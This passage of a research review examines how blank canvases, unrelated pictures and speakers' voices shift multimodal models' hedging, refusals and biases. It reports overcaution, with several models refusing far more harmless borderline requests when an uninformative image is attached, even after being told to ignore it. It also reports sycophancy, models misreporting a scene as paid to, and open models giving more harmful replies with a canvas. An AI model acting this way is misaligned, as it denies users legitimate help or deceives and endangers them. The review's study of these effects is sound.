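InternVL3 and Gemma often misread the scenes, which could explain much of their drop. Qwen2.5-VL 3B read every scene correctly when asked only for the position, and it always gave the right number when told to add or subtract three with no mention of pay. It had trouble applying the payment rule to a number it had not yet written down. When it wrote its reading before its report, it misreported the position as it was paid to on 117 of 120 pictures.

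The picture did not make this model much more honest. Of the 33 reports that did not give the false position the model was paid to report, 20 were true and 13 were wrong in some other way. When the model was also told that the client wanted the true position, it still gave the false one it was paid to report on every text scene and on 116 of the 120 pictures.

These results depend heavily on wording. Across five paraphrases of the payment sentence, Qwen2.5-VL 3B misreported as paid on 7 to 120 of the text scenes. The models were also small and the scenes artificial.

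Pi and colleagues found that models defend written facts better than facts in pictures, but here written facts led to more falsehoods. A simple explanation for both results is that models use a written value more reliably than one they have to read from a picture, whether the task is to defend it or to distort it. Testing a model only with text could therefore make it look either better or worse than it would be with pictures.

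### Measuring how sure a model is

A model can become less certain without changing its answer. To detect this in a yes-or-no question, an experimenter can use the decision margin, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, define as

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive margin means the model favours "yes", and a margin near zero means it is nearly undecided. If P(yes) is 0.8 and P(no) is 0.2, the margin is log 4, or about 1.39.

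Wang and colleagues asked four open VLMs questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They found that the margin with the passage, m₁, was roughly a straight-line function of the margin without it, m₀:

m₁ ≈ a·m₀ + b

When LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether an object was in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The table applies this line to five starting points, assuming that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers.

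| P(yes) without passage | Margin without | Margin with | P(yes) with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 80% | 1.39 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 50% | 0 | −1.05 | 26% |
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.81 | 14% |
| 5% | −2.94 | −2.67 | 6% |

Because a is less than 1, the passage pulls large margins toward zero here, which is a kind of hedging. Because b is negative, it also pushes every answer toward "no". This push is not hedging, since a firm "no" commits the model as much as a firm "yes". In the fourth row the model becomes more certain, with P(no) rising from 80 to 86 per cent.

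The answer changes from "yes" to "no" if m₀ lies between 0 and −b/a, which is 1.91 here. The model therefore keeps its "yes" only if it initially gave that answer a probability of at least 87 per cent. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that most of the changed answers started with small margins.

Introducing the passage as a caption "possibly related" to the image made it change more answers in some models. On one benchmark, the passage changed 4 per cent of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers on its own and 42 per cent with this introduction. The introduction gives a model some reason to take the passage into account, so the larger figure does not measure the effect of clearly irrelevant text.

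Wang and colleagues suggest that the straight line comes from attention. The weights a position gives to everything it attends to must add up to 1, so an added passage takes weight from the picture and the question. If the original input keeps a share λ of the weight, then as a first approximation

m₁ ≈ λ·m₀ + (1 − λ)·m_C

where m_C is the margin that the added passage would favour by itself. They call this a partial explanation, not a proven cause. The same reasoning should apply to an irrelevant picture, because visual tokens compete for attention too, but they tested only irrelevant text.

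Irrelevant text may also make models more cautious in longer answers. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues found that models given such text wrote shorter descriptions of a picture and kept to the most obvious objects. Leaving out doubtful details is a form of hedging that counting words like "perhaps" would miss.

Abstention is hard to measure because the results can depend heavily on the reference sentence used. *To See or To Please* (2026) studies how models respond to blank images, using reference sentences such as "The image is not visible." One category of response covers about 1 per cent of cases with one reference sentence and 93 per cent with another.

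### Distraction is not hedging

Many studies of irrelevant input record only whether the answer is correct. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues added unrelated pictures to science questions that had none. InternVL2-1B's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 79.7 per cent, while GPT-4o's fell only from 93.5 to 93.0. Misleading or irrelevant text usually lowered accuracy more than pictures did. InternVL2-2B lost 9 points with added text and 4.6 with an added picture.

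These figures show distraction but can't show hedging, because a model loses a mark both for giving a confident wrong answer and for declining to answer. A model can also become much less certain without losing a mark, as in the first row of the table of margins, where the answer is still "yes".

Parts of a relevant picture can also mislead a model. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave models counting and identification tasks involving familiar subjects. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. They attribute the errors to background cues that prompt the model to rely on what it learned about the subject in training. A model misled in this way could give a wrong answer without hedging.

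### Does a picture's mood make a model hedge?

No published study seems to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from text alone. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context made models' replies both more sycophantic and more hedged, often most strongly when the emotion was negative. The models softened their disagreement with qualifications and empathy, and expressed agreement with more certainty. Some of this could be tact toward an upset user, and a model has no reason to show such tact when the emotional context is just an unrelated picture of a funeral.

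To test the effect of pictures, an experimenter could first measure each model's margin on several hundred yes-or-no questions that need no picture. They would then ask each question with pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, matched for subject and detail, and with a blank canvas, and fit a separate line for every picture. If unpleasant pictures make a model hedge, their lines should have a smaller slope a than those for the matched neutral pictures. If they only make the model more inclined to say "no", the difference should appear in b. Asking each question in both positive and negative form would help separate a preference for the word "no" from doubt about the claim.

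Because the same pictures are used repeatedly, as noted earlier, the slopes would have to be compared across pictures, not across individual answers. A second version could offer "I'm not sure" as a third answer to measure abstention directly. Recording accuracy in both versions would show whether the pictures simply distract the model. To test sycophancy as well, the user would object to each answer in the same words, and the experimenter would compare how often the model changed its answer after gloomy and neutral pictures on questions where its margin had been the same.

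## Does attaching any picture change what a model refuses?

A model may refuse a request instead of just hedging its answer. Researchers call this over-refusal when the request is harmless. For example, some models refuse to explain how phishing emails fool people because the question resembles one a criminal would ask, though the user may only want to protect a relative.

Most tests of over-refusal with pictures vary what the picture contains. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the written request is always "Describe the image", and the picture contains either a harmful written instruction or a harmless one, such as how to make a cake. *CSR-Bench* (2026) includes 296 pairs of pictures and texts that are harmless when taken together, although either the picture or the text looks sensitive. Neither design shows whether the model would have refused less often without a picture. Zhang and colleagues tested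 this by keeping the words fixed and attaching a blank picture.

### The same request with a blank canvas

They sent each of 300 requests to four commercial models twice, once as text alone and once with a white canvas. One hundred were neutral, everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. Another hundred were borderline requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark with many requests that sound harmful but are not. The last hundred were harmless requests from JailbreakBench, on the same topics as that benchmark's harmful ones. GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows the percentage refused without the canvas and then with it.

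| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Same topics as harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

On borderline requests, the increases in the first three models are far too large to be due to chance. The small decrease in Gemini 2.5 Flash is not statistically significant.

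These borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, because they came from the top of a file sorted by topic. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of OR-Bench's ten topics. Refusals rose by 52 points for Claude and 36 for GPT-4o mini, close to the first results, but Flash-Lite's increase was 35 points instead of 23. Refusals rose for every topic on every model, though the most affected topics differed between models. Claude went from refusing 2 of the 30 requests about deception to refusing 26, while Flash-Lite's largest rise was for sexual content.

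A picture might also change the style of a reply so that it is misclassified as a refusal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second judge, the increases were 57, 34 and 35 points. Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels for 100 replies from a related experiment. GPT-5 mini overcounted refusals by about 4 points more with a picture than without, with a 95 per cent interval from −8 to 16. An error of 16 points would still leave most of the effect in Claude and GPT-4o mini, but it could account for over two-thirds of the 23-point rise first measured in Flash-Lite.

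### A lower threshold for refusing

Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a shifted threshold rather than general caution. The threshold is an example of a decision criterion, the amount of evidence a model needs before it gives a certain answer. As an invented example, suppose a model scores every request for danger from 0 to 100 and refuses anything above 60. A request for a bread recipe scores 5, a question about how con artists win trust scores 50, and a request to write a phishing email scores 90. If the canvas lowers the threshold to 40, the model still answers the bread request and refuses the phishing request, but it now also refuses the question about con artists.

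If the canvas made a model more cautious in general, the model would also refuse more neutral requests, such as those for bread recipes. But Claude and GPT-4o mini refused 2 per cent of neutral requests with or without it. Flash-Lite refused 13 more of the 100 neutral requests when the canvas was attached, so it fits the threshold account less well.

The canvas might instead leave the threshold at 60 but make the model react more strongly to sensitive words, so that the question about con artists scores 70 and the recipe still scores 5. The refusal rates are consistent with both explanations, but they rule out a uniform increase in the odds of refusal. For Claude, the canvas raised refusals of borderline requests from 12 to 63 per cent, which multiplied the odds of refusal by about 12. Multiplying the odds for neutral requests by the same amount would have raised their refusals from 2 to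 about 20 per cent. Either the neutral requests were so far below the threshold that lowering it made no difference, or the canvas affects only requests that already seem sensitive.

### Is the input simply longer?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a longer input alone makes the open model Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more often. They compared canvases of three sizes with the neutral padding described earlier. With nothing added, the model refused 54 of the 100 borderline requests.

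| Tokens added | Refused with padding (%) | Refused with canvas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47 | 73 |
| About 260 | 50 | 76 |
| About 2,310 | 54 | 86 |

Both conditions used the same requests, so it is possible to check each request separately. At the largest size, the published figures imply these counts:

| | Refused with canvas | Answered with canvas |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused with padding** | 53 | 1 |
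| **Answered with padding** | 33 | 13 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 34 requests whose outcome differed. The other 66 had the same outcome in both conditions, so they do not show which condition leads to more refusals. If the canvas and the padding had the same effect, each of the 34 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a fair coin toss. The probability that at most one falls on the padding side is

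(1 + 34) / 2³⁴ = 35 / 17,179,869,184 ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁹

The 1 is the number of ways that none of the 34 can fall on that side, and the 34 is the number of ways that exactly one can. Doubling the result to allow for an equally lopsided outcome in the other direction gives p ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹, or about 4 in a billion. The size of the effect is (33 − 1) / 100, or 32 percentage points.

In another test on the same model, Zhang and colleagues checked whether words about an image could be responsible. They wrote a system message that mentioned an image but was true whether or not one was attached. With this message in both conditions, attaching the canvas raised refusals from 59 to 79 per cent. Twenty requests changed from answered to refused, and none changed the other way.

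### Does it matter which picture it is?

A line drawing of a rabbit also raised refusals in the three affected commercial models, so the effect is not specific to empty canvases. But the size of the effect depended on the picture in some models. The table shows the rise in refusals of borderline requests, in percentage points, compared with text alone.

| Attached image | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
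|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 38 | 31 | 23 |
| Black square of the same size | not tested | 27 | 45 |
| White strip | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| Strip of the same size with a typed caption | 60 | 30 | 57 |

The caption described a mountain landscape and was unrelated to the requests. Comparing the strips separates the effect of a picture's presence from the effect of its content. For Claude, the blank strip gives a presence effect of 32 points, and the caption adds a content effect of 28. For GPT-4o mini, the presence effect is 29 points and the content effect is only 1.

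Zhang and colleagues checked that this did not depend on one caption by comparing three captions and three drawings with a blank canvas of the same size. In Claude and Flash-Lite, captions and drawings each raised refusals by an average of 23 to 25 points more than the blank canvas did. In GPT-4o mini, refusals were the same with captions as with the blank canvas and 8 points lower with drawings, though still far above the rate without a picture.

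Flash-Lite refused 22 more requests with the black square than with the white one, and every request it refused with the white square it also refused with the black one. The line drawing raised Flash-Lite's refusals by 53 points compared with text alone. The effect of the drawing's content would be 30 points if measured against the white square, but only 8 if measured against the black one.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, canvas size affected refusals more than colour did. The smallest canvases (256 by 256 pixels) raised refusals by 20 to 23 points, and the largest (1,536 by 1,536 pixels) raised them by 35 to 39. The effect grew with size for white, grey and black canvases. In GPT-4o mini, canvases of these two sizes had almost the same effect.

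### The model or the company running it?

A company could apply stricter filters to requests with attachments. The scoring counted an empty reply as a refusal, so if a filter blocked an answer, the model would appear to have refused.

Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Gemma 3 12B both on their own server and through Amazon's commercial service. The canvas raised refusals from 5 to 12 per cent on their server and from 6 to 13 per cent on Amazon's, so the service made almost no difference. But this model responds only weakly to the canvas, and the test does not show how much the providers of Claude or Gemini contribute to the larger effects in those models.

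Qwen3-VL-8B gives better evidence that a large effect can come from the model itself. The researchers ran it on their own server with no filter, and the canvas raised its refusals by 32, 28 and 29 points in three separate runs. They had chosen it for further study because it showed the largest effect among five open models. Selecting a model this way tends to favour results inflated by chance, but the later runs gave nearly the same figure.

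The other four open models showed no reliable change. Refusals rose by 9 points in Gemma 3 12B and 7 in InternVL3-8B, stayed the same in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell by 1 in Pixtral-12B. The 9-point rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Across three successive versions of Qwen, the canvas raised refusals sharply only in the newest. Refusals rose from 72 to 80 per cent in Qwen2-VL, from 37 to 38 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 54 to 82 in Qwen3-VL. Safety training may have caused the larger rise in Qwen3-VL, but the vision encoder and the training data changed too.

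### Telling the model to ignore the picture

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the picture. Zhang and colleagues did this with a system message saying that the image was a fixed placeholder with no information about the request, and that the model should respond as it would without one. The table shows the percentage of borderline requests refused.

| Model | Text only | Canvas | Canvas and instruction |
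|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 14 | 47 |

The instruction reduced the canvas's effect by only 6 to 12 points in the three models that the canvas had affected, and the 6-point reduction in Flash-Lite could be due to chance. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the canvas alone had no effect, refusals were 32 points higher with the canvas and the instruction than with text alone.

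A follow-up on Gemini 2.5 Flash tested the instruction in parts, this time with no picture attached. The model refused 14 per cent of requests with no system message and 24 per cent with a message that only told it to respond to the text. Adding a statement that any attached file was an uninformative placeholder raised the figure to 40 per cent. Replacing the word "file" with "image" made little difference, with 39 per cent refused. Most of the rise in this model therefore came from the system message.

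This makes the results for the other three models harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the full instruction on them without a picture. If the instruction adds refusals of its own, it might remove more of the canvas's effect than the table suggests. Ong's instruction to ignore the image raised the same problem in the cooperation game.

### What the canvas prevents

A lower threshold should also stop some harmful replies. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests from OR-Bench, built the same way as the borderline ones. The second column gives the percentage that produced a harmful reply, first without the canvas and then with it.

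| Model | Harmful replies (%) | Change in refusals of borderline requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 → 0 | +51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 5 | +23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 1 | +34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 → 13 | −3 |

Claude benefits substantially from the canvas. The reduction in GPT-4o mini's harmful replies rests on five requests and is not quite significant (p = 0.06). Without the canvas, Qwen3-VL-8B produced harmful replies to only 2 per cent of these requests, so the canvas could prevent very few, but the model's refusals of borderline requests still rose by 29 points.

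Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Let π be their share of the traffic, Δ_b the rise in wrongly refused requests and Δ_h the fall in harmful replies. The canvas is worthwhile only if one harmful reply is worse than one wrongful refusal by a factor of at least

k = ((1 − π) / π) × (Δ_b / Δ_h)

For Claude, Δ_b / Δ_h is 51 / 18, or about 2.8. If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, k is 99 × 2.8, or about 280. It falls to about 26 if 10 per cent are harmful.

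The formula assumes that every harmless request is borderline, but the canvas hardly changed Claude's refusals of neutral requests. The formula therefore applies only to requests that sound sensitive, which are probably harmful more often than requests in general. If k were calculated for all of a company's traffic, it would be much lower for the same share of harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that as models improve, the benefit shrinks while the drawback does not. Their data show that the two do not always go together, but they do not show a trend over time. Of the four commercial models, the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, benefited most, and the oldest, GPT-4o mini, benefited less. The claim cannot be tested on the Qwen models either, because even the oldest of the three produced harmful replies to only 2 per cent of requests.

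### Models that become less careful

In two of the open models, the canvas instead made harmful replies to harmful requests more common. The rate rose from 48 to 81 per cent in Pixtral-12B and from 37 to 76 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In LLaVA, all 39 requests whose outcome changed went from a harmless reply to a harmful one. In one example, a model warned that phishing was illegal before answering the text-only request, but with the canvas attached it gave a detailed guide without first warning the user.

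Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) had already found signs of such an effect inside older open models in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. When they attached blank images to harmful requests, the models' activations moved toward those for safe requests. The movement was along a direction similar in kind to the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers.

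The results in *Reimagining Safety Alignment with an Image* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fit neither pattern. The researchers mainly aimed to optimise an image to make a model safer and more helpful, but they also tested the ordinary images they started from. The table gives the results for those ordinary images on LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral. Jailbreak prompts are requests worded to get around a model's safety training.

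| Attached image | Everyday requests refused (%) | Borderline requests refused (%) | Jailbreak prompts resisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 14.8 | 36.7 |
| White | 1.5 | 10.5 | 45.3 |
| Black | 1.5 | 11.9 | 40.6 |
| Grey | 2.5 | 12.6 | 39.3 |
| Random noise | 3.0 | 11.0 | 38.3 |
| Nature | 3.0 | 11.5 | 41.7 |

With every image tested, the model refused fewer borderline requests and resisted more jailbreak prompts. This suggests that it became better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, since a general change in its willingness to refuse would have made it refuse more of both or fewer of both.

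The scoring may also explain the results. Xia and colleagues identified refusals of borderline requests by typical refusal phrases, but counted a jailbreak prompt as resisted whenever the reply contained nothing harmful. If an image made the model's replies vaguer, both figures could improve even if the model judged danger no better. Some of the jailbreak prompts also contained text optimised to work in a particular form, which an added image could disrupt. Most of the differences are a few points, and the table includes no significance tests.

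### Is an attachment a sensible warning sign?

People may attach pictures more often when they ask for something risky, such as help to get into an account shown in a screenshot. If so, a model could reasonably treat any attachment as weak evidence of harm. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm given a picture = odds of harm before knowing whether there is a picture × P(picture | harmful) / P(picture | harmless)

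If pictures are twice as common with harmful requests as with harmless ones, attaching one to a recipe request with a 0.01 per cent chance of being harmful raises that chance to about 0.02 per cent, which should not change the reply. For a borderline request, the chance rises from 30 per cent to 46 per cent, which might change it. This would produce much the same pattern as in Claude and GPT-4o mini, so the shifted threshold does not in itself show that anything is wrong.

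Zhang and colleagues accept that they cannot measure how attachments relate to risk in real traffic, but they argue that a sensible rule based on whether a picture is attached should give the same result for every uninformative picture. As evidence that the models are not following such a rule, they note that the picture's colour and size matter, that attaching a picture has opposite effects in different models, and that the instruction does not remove the effect.

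The colour result is hard to explain as a response to risk, since a black square isn't obviously more suspicious than a white one. The captions are weaker evidence, because attackers put instructions into pictures as text, so a model might reasonably refuse more often when a picture has writing in it. The opposite effects show that at least some models respond badly, but not which ones.

The reply works less well for GPT-4o mini, whose refusals rose by 25 to 33 points with each of the ten images in the main comparison, whatever the image's colour, size or content. That is close to what would happen if the model reacted only to whether an image was attached. It also still refused 36 per cent of requests after the system message had called the picture a fixed placeholder. This counts against the model because a user did not choose such a picture, so it should not be treated as evidence of the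 user's intentions.

The warning-sign explanation is therefore still possible for GPT-4o mini, but much less convincing for Flash-Lite. In either case, people who ask harmless but sensitive questions get more refusals.

### Ordinary photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested no natural photographs and chose none of their pictures for emotional content, so their results do not show how a beach scene or a funeral would affect refusals. Xia and colleagues tested only one nature image, on one older model, and it slightly lowered refusals of borderline requests.

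A photograph could have a larger effect than a blank canvas, as the drawings did in Claude, or a smaller one, as they did in GPT-4o mini. It could also suggest who is asking. For example, a question about phishing might seem more innocent with a picture of a classroom than with a picture of someone in a mask. The two pictures might also differ in mood, but this would still be an effect of the information in them.

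An experimenter could measure how a picture's mood affects refusals by pairing matched photographs, as in the test proposed for hedging, with borderline requests that the model refuses about half the time when the photograph is neutral. Claude already refused 71 per cent of the borderline requests with the typed caption attached, which leaves little room for a sad picture to raise refusals.

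## Does a speaker's voice change a model's decisions when the words stay the same?

A spoken request carries information about the speaker, such as approximate age and sex, accent and sometimes mood. Older voice assistants lost most of this information because they gave the language model only a transcript. An audio-language model takes the recording itself. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which is much like that of a VLM but with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder.

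Speech allows a cleaner experiment than pictures because an accurate transcript leaves out only how the speaker said the words, while a caption always leaves out some of what a photograph shows. An experimenter can have several voices read the same script and compare the model's answers. Comparing answers to a recording with answers to the written script is less informative about the voice, because the difference also includes the effects of receiving any audio at all (the counterpart of a presence effect) and of any words the model misheard.

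Few studies have done this with a speaker's emotion and measured decisions. There is more evidence on sex and accent.

### The same patient in writing and in speech

In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) gave six models 170 descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient needed surgery. They made 36 voice profiles by cloning the voices of 16 speakers, four of whom supplied six speaking styles each. The table shows the percentage of patients for whom each model recommended surgery. The transcripts came from speech-recognition software. In the last two columns, the model worked out a likely diagnosis before making its recommendation.

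| Model | Written case | Transcript | Recording | Written case, diagnosis first | Recording, diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5 | 19.4 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 21.2 | 31.8 | 6.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6 | 14.8 | 75.3 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 11.2 | 5.3 | 20.6 | 22.7 | 27.6 |
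| DeSTA2.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 88.8 | 26.8 | 28.5 |

Replacing the written case with a recording changed the rate by up to 35 percentage points, upwards in some models and downwards in others. Tam and Chen take this as a sign that the models respond to cues in the voice. But a transcript, which contains no voice, changed Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's rate by 83 points, far more than the recording did, even though the transcription software got only about 6 per cent of the words wrong. A model this sensitive to small differences in the text has no stable answer about surgery for a voice to change. Tam and Chen also counted "maybe" as a no, so some of the drops could be hedging.

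When the models diagnosed first, the gap between the written case and the recording fell below 5 points in every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning also made the choice of picture matter much less in Ong's cooperation game.

Comparisons between voices are better evidence because every condition includes a recording. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had the largest age gap, recommending surgery for 85 per cent of patients with young voices and 74 per cent of those with old ones. DeSTA2.5 had the largest gap between the sexes, with 94 per cent for male voices and 84 per cent for female ones. After a diagnosis, no model differed significantly by sex, but five of the six still differed by age, and the direction had reversed in two of those five.

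There were at most six older speakers, and the significance tests treat every answer as independent even though many answers come from the same speaker. The older voices were also slower, and the speech-recognition software made more errors on them (8.9 per cent of words, against 6.1 per cent for young voices). If the models also made more errors on older voices, misheard symptoms could explain part of the age gap.

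The published figures are also not entirely consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate with recordings is 31.8 per cent in the comparison with text, but 19.7 per cent for male voices and 18.8 per cent for female voices. If the figures by gender are right, speech lowered the model's rate instead of raising it.

### Could the models recognise the emotion?

The speaker's emotion made little difference to most models' surgery recommendations. But Tam and Chen found that most of the models could not recognise the emotion, so this is weak evidence that they would ignore an emotion they did recognise. The two Gemini and two Qwen models scored between 0.2 and 17 per cent, where guessing among the six styles would score about 17 per cent. GPT-4o-mini scored zero on emotion, age and sex, probably because it declined to answer. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination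 in generative AI*, found that the related GPT-4o Audio refuses to infer a speaker's gender.

DeSTA2.5 recognised the speaker's emotion 40.5 per cent of the time. It recommended surgery in 85 per cent of cases with happy voices and 92.5 per cent with sad ones. A doctor might also take a sad voice as a sign of pain, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. The data come from only four speakers.

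The cloning may have weakened the emotion. Tam and Chen made three versions of every sentence and kept the one that speech-recognition software transcribed most accurately, which could favour a plain delivery. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named the speaking style correctly 54 per cent of the time when Koduru and colleagues tested it on original recordings from the same collection, compared with 17 per cent for the cloned voices. The two tests also differed in other ways, but experimenters who clone voices should check that people can still hear the emotion.

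Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested this in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. They wrote neutral and frustrated versions of 353 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following. A synthetic voice then read each version in both a neutral and a frustrated tone. They used 55 voices in total, but the same voice for all four recordings of a task.

With neutral words, the frustrated tone changed the accuracy of eight recent models by between −2.6 and +7.7 points, and in seven of them the change could be due to chance. The models may have seemed unaffected because they didn't recognise the frustration. When Luo and colleagues asked them to label the tone, no model identified the frustrated voice correctly in more than 3.1 per cent of recordings. Ten people who listened to excerpts were right 65 per cent of the time, so the frustration was audible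 but mild. On the same excerpts, the models were right 48 to 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Seven of the eight did recognise strong anger performed by actors, in 73 to 100 per cent of clips.

The results for frustrated words are more informative. Even when the voice was neutral, the models labelled these recordings as frustrated 40 to 75 per cent of the time, yet their accuracy changed by less than 4 points. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found when they put emotional sentences before questions with a correct answer.

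A model can also respond to a tone that it fails to name. MiMo-V2.6-Flash labelled under 2 per cent of the frustrated voices as frustrated, but it was 7.7 points more accurate with them (95 per cent interval 3.0 to 12.2). The gain appeared in all four types of task, and a gain this large is unlikely to be a chance result of testing eight models. Perhaps the frustrated voice was easier to understand.

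Some information about tone is present inside the models but is lost before they answer. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of two open models to tell which of two recordings of a task sounded frustrated. Using vectors from the middle of the audio encoder, it was right 67 and 69 per cent of the time. At the position where the model produces its answer, accuracy fell to 61 and 54 per cent, the latter no better than chance. Koduru and colleagues found a larger loss with more distinct styles, such as whispering and laughing. Their classifier identified the style 82 to 85 per cent of the time from the later layers of the encoder, while the three models that could describe it in words were right 20, 23 and 54 per cent of the time. One of them, Chroma-4B, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughing.

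The voice may matter more where there is no single correct answer. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) reports that models were slightly more likely to wrongly agree with a user who spoke fast than with one who spoke slowly. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that models' compliance with harmful requests varies with the emotion in the voice, even when the words and the speaker are the same.

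### Men's and women's voices

Models recognise a speaker's sex much more reliably than their mood. In Tam and Chen's test, every model except GPT-4o-mini identified the speaker's sex correctly at least 96 per cent of the time.

Holtermann and colleagues played eight models 1,370 clips of everyday speech, in which women and men said the same things. The models had to choose which of two terms best described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". For comparison, the models also received the words as text with a typically male or female name in front. The measure is the log odds ratio,

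log [odds of the male-stereotyped term for men / odds of the same term for women]

For professions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 with voices and 0.23 with names. If it described half the women as lawyers, these scores would mean it described 65 per cent of the men as lawyers after hearing their voices and 56 per cent after reading their names.

Most of the other models were also more biased with voices than with names, though by less. GPT-4o Audio, which declines to infer gender, was an exception. Models that were poor at telling men's voices from women's showed almost no bias. A voice may be a clearer sign of sex than a first name, so this does not show that sound itself increases stereotyping. The question also forced the models to choose between two stereotypes based on speech unrelated to either.

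*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models recordings of 91 actors speaking the same 12 sentences. It used more open tasks, such as suggesting three hobbies the speaker might enjoy or reviewing the speaker as a job candidate. When comparing two groups, such as men and women, the score is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change for both groups to receive the same mix. A score of 0 means no difference, and 100 means no overlap.

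The average score was 14 for hobbies and 2 for job reviews. DeSTA2.5 scored highest for hobbies, at 46, and suggested cooking and yoga more often to women and hiking and martial arts more often to men. A score of 46 leaves an overlap of 54 per cent between the two distributions, although Lin and colleagues write that they barely overlap at this level. To test significance, Lin and colleagues shuffled whole speakers between the groups instead of single answers, which avoids the weakness in Tam and Chen's tests.

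The low score for job reviews is reassuring only if the reviews are specific. When Lin and colleagues compared accents instead of sexes, four of the models scored zero on this task, which suggests they gave almost every speaker the same assessment.

### Accents

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to put the same questions to three models in six English accents, then compared how helpful the 2,880 answers were. When another model scored each answer separately, accent made no significant difference. When it compared answers in pairs, those given to Eastern European speakers lost 192 times and won 142 times (p = 0.007, or about 0.04 after correcting for the choice of the worst of six accents). Eighteen human raters also found these answers less helpful than those given to American speakers.

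The models identified 19 per cent of the accents correctly, when guessing would give 17, and called nearly every speaker American. As with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, this does not rule out an influence. But each accent had only one male and one female voice, so the result could be due to those two people, or to mishearing. Accent mattered most in LFM2-Audio, which had an error rate of 57 per cent when transcribing the Eastern European speakers and 15 per cent for the southern British ones, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. The other two models transcribed all the accents about equally well.

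### When should the voice matter?

A voice can be a good reason for a model to answer differently because it normally belongs to the person asking, whereas a beach photograph attached to a question about savings gives little reliable information about that person. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models (2026)* describes models that gave children the same step-by-step guidance as adults on activities that are risky for a child, such as those involving electricity, when the child's voice should have changed the answer.

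In *CliniCAST*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested another case where the voice should affect the decision. They made 2,400 pairs of recordings in which a patient says the same words with and without audible symptoms, such as coughing or pausing for breath, and asked 14 models how urgent each case was. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the version with symptoms as more urgent in 48 per cent of pairs and less urgent in 11 per cent. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B barely responded to the symptoms, giving both versions the same rating in 98 per cent of pairs, although its recommendations had changed by 22 points between text and speech in Tam and Chen's study.

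In a second test, the patients said they felt fine but had audible symptoms, and the models judged whether the words matched the sound. Gemini 3 Flash reported a mismatch in 74 per cent of recordings and GPT-Audio in 29 per cent. Every recording contained a mismatch, so a model that tended to answer "inconsistent" would score well without recognising the symptoms.

Researchers disagree about which responses to a speaker's voice are appropriate. *ParaS2S* (2025) gives its highest score to replies that adapt to the speaker, such as those that guide a child who tries to buy alcohol or suggest different swimwear to men and women. Lin and colleagues would count the difference in swimwear suggestions as bias if the speaker's sex had no bearing on the request.

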